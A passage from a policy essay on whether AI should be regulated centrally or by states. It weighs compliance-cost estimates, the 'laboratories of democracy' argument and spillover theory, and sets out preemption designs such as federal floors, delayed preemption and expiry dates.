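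The best-known estimate of compliance costs is for Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) calculated in *Unintended Costs* that the act would leave the state with about 40,000 fewer jobs and nearly $7 billion less output in 2030. They assumed that the act would raise production costs by 1 percent in six industries, including health care and housing, and ran the increase through an economic model. The Common Sense Institute (2025), which published the study, calls the 1 percent highly conservative and says it chose the figure partly because data were limited. The study also leaves out most effects on consumers, so it doesn't count the benefit when an employer fixes a biased hiring program.

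Europe's data protection law raised production costs by 0.1 to 0.6 percent, according to research cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). As a rough comparison, if job losses are proportional to the rise in costs, an increase in that range would mean 4,000 to 24,000 lost jobs in Colorado instead of 40,000. The institute's own estimate for hiring and other personnel decisions alone was 1,480 jobs, which also rests on an assumed rise in spending.

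The institute, founded by business and community leaders, describes itself as a leading voice for free enterprise. Grantable's *Common Sense Institute*, a profile based on tax filings, lists $4.7 million in grants from 38 funders between 2020 and 2025. The largest funder, the Adolph Coors Foundation, gave $1.4 million. These grants went to the institute as a whole, so they do not show who paid for the Colorado study.

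The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, then applied the Colorado method to the whole country. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) warn of up to 713,000 lost jobs by 2030 if productivity fell by 1 percent. They describe the 1 percent fall as the institute's projection for Colorado, but the institute took the figure from a Florida study, which had assumed it.

A still larger figure comes from a trade association that lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) arrives at its total in two steps:

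- **$561 billion in tax revenue.** The association took an outside estimate that AI will raise American output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and credited the entire gain to preemption, as if state laws would otherwise prevent all of it.
- **$39 billion in cheaper federal contracts.** It assumed that uniform rules would increase the use of AI by 20 percent among firms that sell professional services to the government.

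*A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules*, also from CCIA, estimates the gain at up to $269 billion.

Regulators' own figures have problems too. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits will cost 52,326 businesses $4.8 billion over ten years, or about $9,200 a year each. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how economists working for the state calculated an earlier estimate. They assumed, for example, that a first risk assessment takes 120 hours at an average wage of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 in total. A business that hired a consultant at $148 an hour would pay $17,760 for the same hours.

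In that version, cybersecurity audits made up $2 billion of about $3.4 billion in first-year costs, and automated decisions only $835 million, so most of the total is not the cost of regulating AI. The agency also claims $282 billion in benefits, largely from less crime, according to IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*. The agency's form lists a less strict alternative as costing more than the rules themselves, perhaps because the agency updated only one of the figures. CalChamber (2025), which represents businesses, called the analysis "paper-thin". Both sides had an interest in the result, since a favourable one would help the agency and an alarming one would help the business groups.

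The Colorado and California figures estimate the cost of having a rule, whereas the third premise concerns the extra cost of having several different ones. *SCITUS* (2026), a Canadian study, comes closer to measuring that. Using data from 15 organisations, it found that those complying separately with each jurisdiction's rules spent 192 to 256 hours on each AI system, for an average of four jurisdictions. Between 60 and 70 percent of the content in their documents overlapped. The sample is small, and the study promotes a unified framework of its own, but the duplication is believable. Governments could remove much of it by agreeing on a common form while keeping their own rules.

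Small companies suffer most from duplicate rules. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion article in Fortune, argues that large companies can afford lawyers for every state while startups cannot, and the research on Europe's data law also found that costs fell mainly on small firms. The article's claim that Chinese companies have a unified national framework is less convincing, given the mixed signals they received about OpenClaw. The argument about small firms has little bearing on California's and New York's frontier laws, which apply mainly to the largest developers.

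### The case for several rule-makers

Supporters of state and local rules can also offer three premises:

1. Lower authorities can act when the centre is stalled.
2. Their laws show which rules work.
3. If one authority makes a mistake, or an industry gains control of it, the others can still protect people.

American privacy law is good evidence for the first premise. California's voters adopted a major privacy law in 2020, while Congress was still debating a national one. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, argues that states have led on technology policy for a decade and that there is no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with their laws. State AI laws seem to have increased the pressure on Congress to act, rather than relieving it as a critic might expect, because companies that face several state laws start asking for a federal one.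 Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, notes that Colorado's act won considerable support for preemption before it took effect.

The evidence that states learn from one another is more mixed. CSIS calls the states test beds and points to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and cloud companies to check on customers who trained such models. Later state bills dropped the shutdown requirement, and the milder ones passed. Legislators learned from the veto what a governor will sign, but because SB 1047 never took effect, they couldn't learn whether its requirements would make models safer.

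Legislators elsewhere can learn more from a law in force. xAI complied with California's SB 53 by publishing a safety plan that Bullock calls "barebones", so they now know that requiring a company to publish a plan does not guarantee a useful one. But the first place to act may be unusual, as with China's policy trials. Few states have California's staff or its access to developers.

The third premise depends on whether the authorities would fail for different reasons. A company that spends heavily on elections in every state might influence all the state authorities, and a weak federal regulator could still be better than fifty weaker ones. But controlling one agency is usually easier than controlling several, especially when different parties run them.

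### Brandeis, Oates and effects that spread

The phrase about states as laboratories comes from Brandeis's (1932) dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. Oklahoma required a licence to make and sell ice, and could refuse one if existing companies already met demand. The New State Ice Company, which had a licence, sued to stop Ernest Liebmann from building a plant without one. The Supreme Court sided with Liebmann. Brandeis would have let the law stand. He wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

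Conversable Economist's *States as the Laboratories of Democracy* (2015) notes the irony that this famous defence of experiments was a dissent. The Oklahoma law at issue was also a good example of regulatory capture, since an established company used it to keep out a competitor. But because ice melts, plants sell it locally, so most of the people who overpaid because of the law lived in Oklahoma.

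Economists have made the same condition more precise. *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (Oates, 1999) surveys the theory of which level of government should do what. Oates's 1972 "decentralization theorem" concerns public services that benefit only the people in one area. If the central government would provide the same amount of a service everywhere and could not do so more cheaply, local governments can do at least as well by providing what their own residents want. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the resulting rule of thumb, which is to give each issue to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its decision.

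Suppose a safety rule would cost a state $10 million and prevent an expected $100 million in harm. If all the harm would fall on the state's own residents, the state would gain $90 million by adopting the rule. If the harm would spread evenly across the country and the state has 5 percent of the population, the rule would save its residents only $5 million. A state government that considered only its own residents would then reject the rule, although the country would still gain $90 million from it.

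Later economists built models in which local control works better only if such spillovers are small, according to *Optimal fiscal federalism*. But *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) found that larger spillovers can favour local control where local governments would spend more than the centre, because everyone benefits from their neighbours' spending.

The exception fits frontier models quite well. Brandeis's condition fails if a state attracts developers with lax rules, because their models can then cause harm anywhere. It holds much better for a state that tries strict rules. If Illinois audits a developer more often, nobody in Ohio becomes more exposed to a cyberattack and some people there may be safer, though Ohioans might pay more for the model or get it later. A state with no large AI companies bears little of that burden, so it may regulate too much. This is the best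 remaining argument for a central limit on how strict states can be.

### A hiring program and a model that can attack networks

The arguments for one rule-maker and for several look very different when applied to particular products. For example, an employer with offices only in Colorado might use a program to rank job applicants, while another company might develop a model that can break into networks anywhere.

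| | Hiring program | Network-attacking model |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Mostly applicants in Colorado | People in any state or country |
| Who can best judge the risk | State civil rights officials and courts | Intelligence agencies and specialist testers |
| Who pays to comply | Many employers and small software companies | A few very large developers |
| Who can correct a bad rule | The voters who live with it | Often not the people it endangers |

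Colorado should probably regulate the hiring program. A bad rule would mostly hurt Coloradans, and they can change it, as they did when they replaced the 2024 act. Reason Foundation's *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers* argued that the act might have made an employer liable for using a program that only filtered out incomplete applications. Vague drafting caused that problem, and Congress could have written an equally vague law for all 50 states. The case for a central rule is stronger for the program's developer, which may be a small company that sells to employers in 20 states.

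The other model needs central testing, because no state can assess it as well as the federal government can. State duties can still serve as a backup while adding little work for the few companies they cover, which can work to the shortest reporting deadline. But if federal testers want to keep a flaw secret until software makers have fixed it, a state should not be able to force its publication, because that would help attackers.

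The case for central rules is weakened because no single product fits all three of its premises well. Far-reaching harm and scarce expertise are strong reasons for central rules on frontier models, but the cost of differing rules is mainly a problem for ordinary business software.

### Where the participants stand

President Trump wrote in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The FRONTIER Act's sponsors no longer agree on whether there should be a single standard. Jay Obernolte wants a uniform rule, while Lori Trahan now wants a federal minimum that states can exceed.

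Republicans are also divided. Sarah Lightner, a Republican state legislator in Michigan, introduced a bill in 2025 that would require yearly outside audits of large developers (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025, *The State of State AI Law*). Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee proposed the amendment that removed the ten-year moratorium from the budget bill. She evidently did not object to preemption itself, because she later drafted a federal AI law that would override conflicting state laws.

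Bullock called the June draft of the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet for frontier safety, but still judged it "net-negative" because it would preempt state laws. He would have accepted preemption that only replaced state audits and reports with equivalent federal ones. But he expected courts to judge state laws by what they do in practice rather than by how lawmakers describe them, in which case the draft would also have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Above all, it would have blocked laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029, when models will probably be more dangerous.

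The AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* goes further and opposes federal preemption generally. It also connects the issue to data centres, because the administration wants to limit local control over where companies build them. Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, is more sympathetic to federal authority but thinks only Congress can preempt state law broadly.

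AI companies disagree about preemption. The trade association behind the $600 billion estimate wants it to be broad. Jung reports that Anthropic has argued that courts should read preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in favour of the states. *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, calls for temporary preemption of certain state laws while Congress writes a national framework.

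### Designs that reduce contradiction

A federal floor prevents most contradictions between safety rules, because a company that meets the strictest one usually meets them all. It helps a small company that sells hiring software in 20 states less. That company would gain more from a set of documents that every state accepts, with extra pages for states that require more.

Congress could also delay preemption until the federal rules work. The Carnegie Endowment notes that when Congress has displaced state laws, it has typically put a substantive federal rule in their place. State law could stay in force until, for example, the federal agency had licensed auditors and every large developer had completed a first audit. Without measurable conditions like these, an official who disliked state laws might declare an empty programme ready.

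An expiry date limits the damage if Congress divides authority between the federal government and the states badly. Bullock shows how long it took to settle that division for electricity. Cities regulated it first, states began taking over in 1907, and in 1935 Congress gave a federal agency control of wholesale sales between states but left sales to households under state control. Nobody could have planned that division when power stations served only customers a few miles away.

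The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed a federal AI transparency law that would displace four kinds of state law, including laws on algorithmic discrimination, for three years. Bullock thinks two years might be better, because ChatGPT had not yet come out three years before he wrote. The period should start only when the federal rules take effect, or developers could spend much of it under neither state nor federal requirements.

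These three designs deal with lower authorities that do too much, but the centre also needs a power to step in when they do too little. Under American air pollution law, if a state fails to produce an adequate plan for clean air, the federal environmental agency can write one for it. The EU could similarly let the AI Office handle complaints from any country that has missed its deadline to appoint an authority, which would give the Danish bank customer somewhere to complain. The AI Office would need many more staff, and some governments might delay on purpose to save money, so the EU would have to charge them for the work.

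Beijing can already override local governments, but it can use that power well only if incident reports reach it without passing through the districts that promoted the product.
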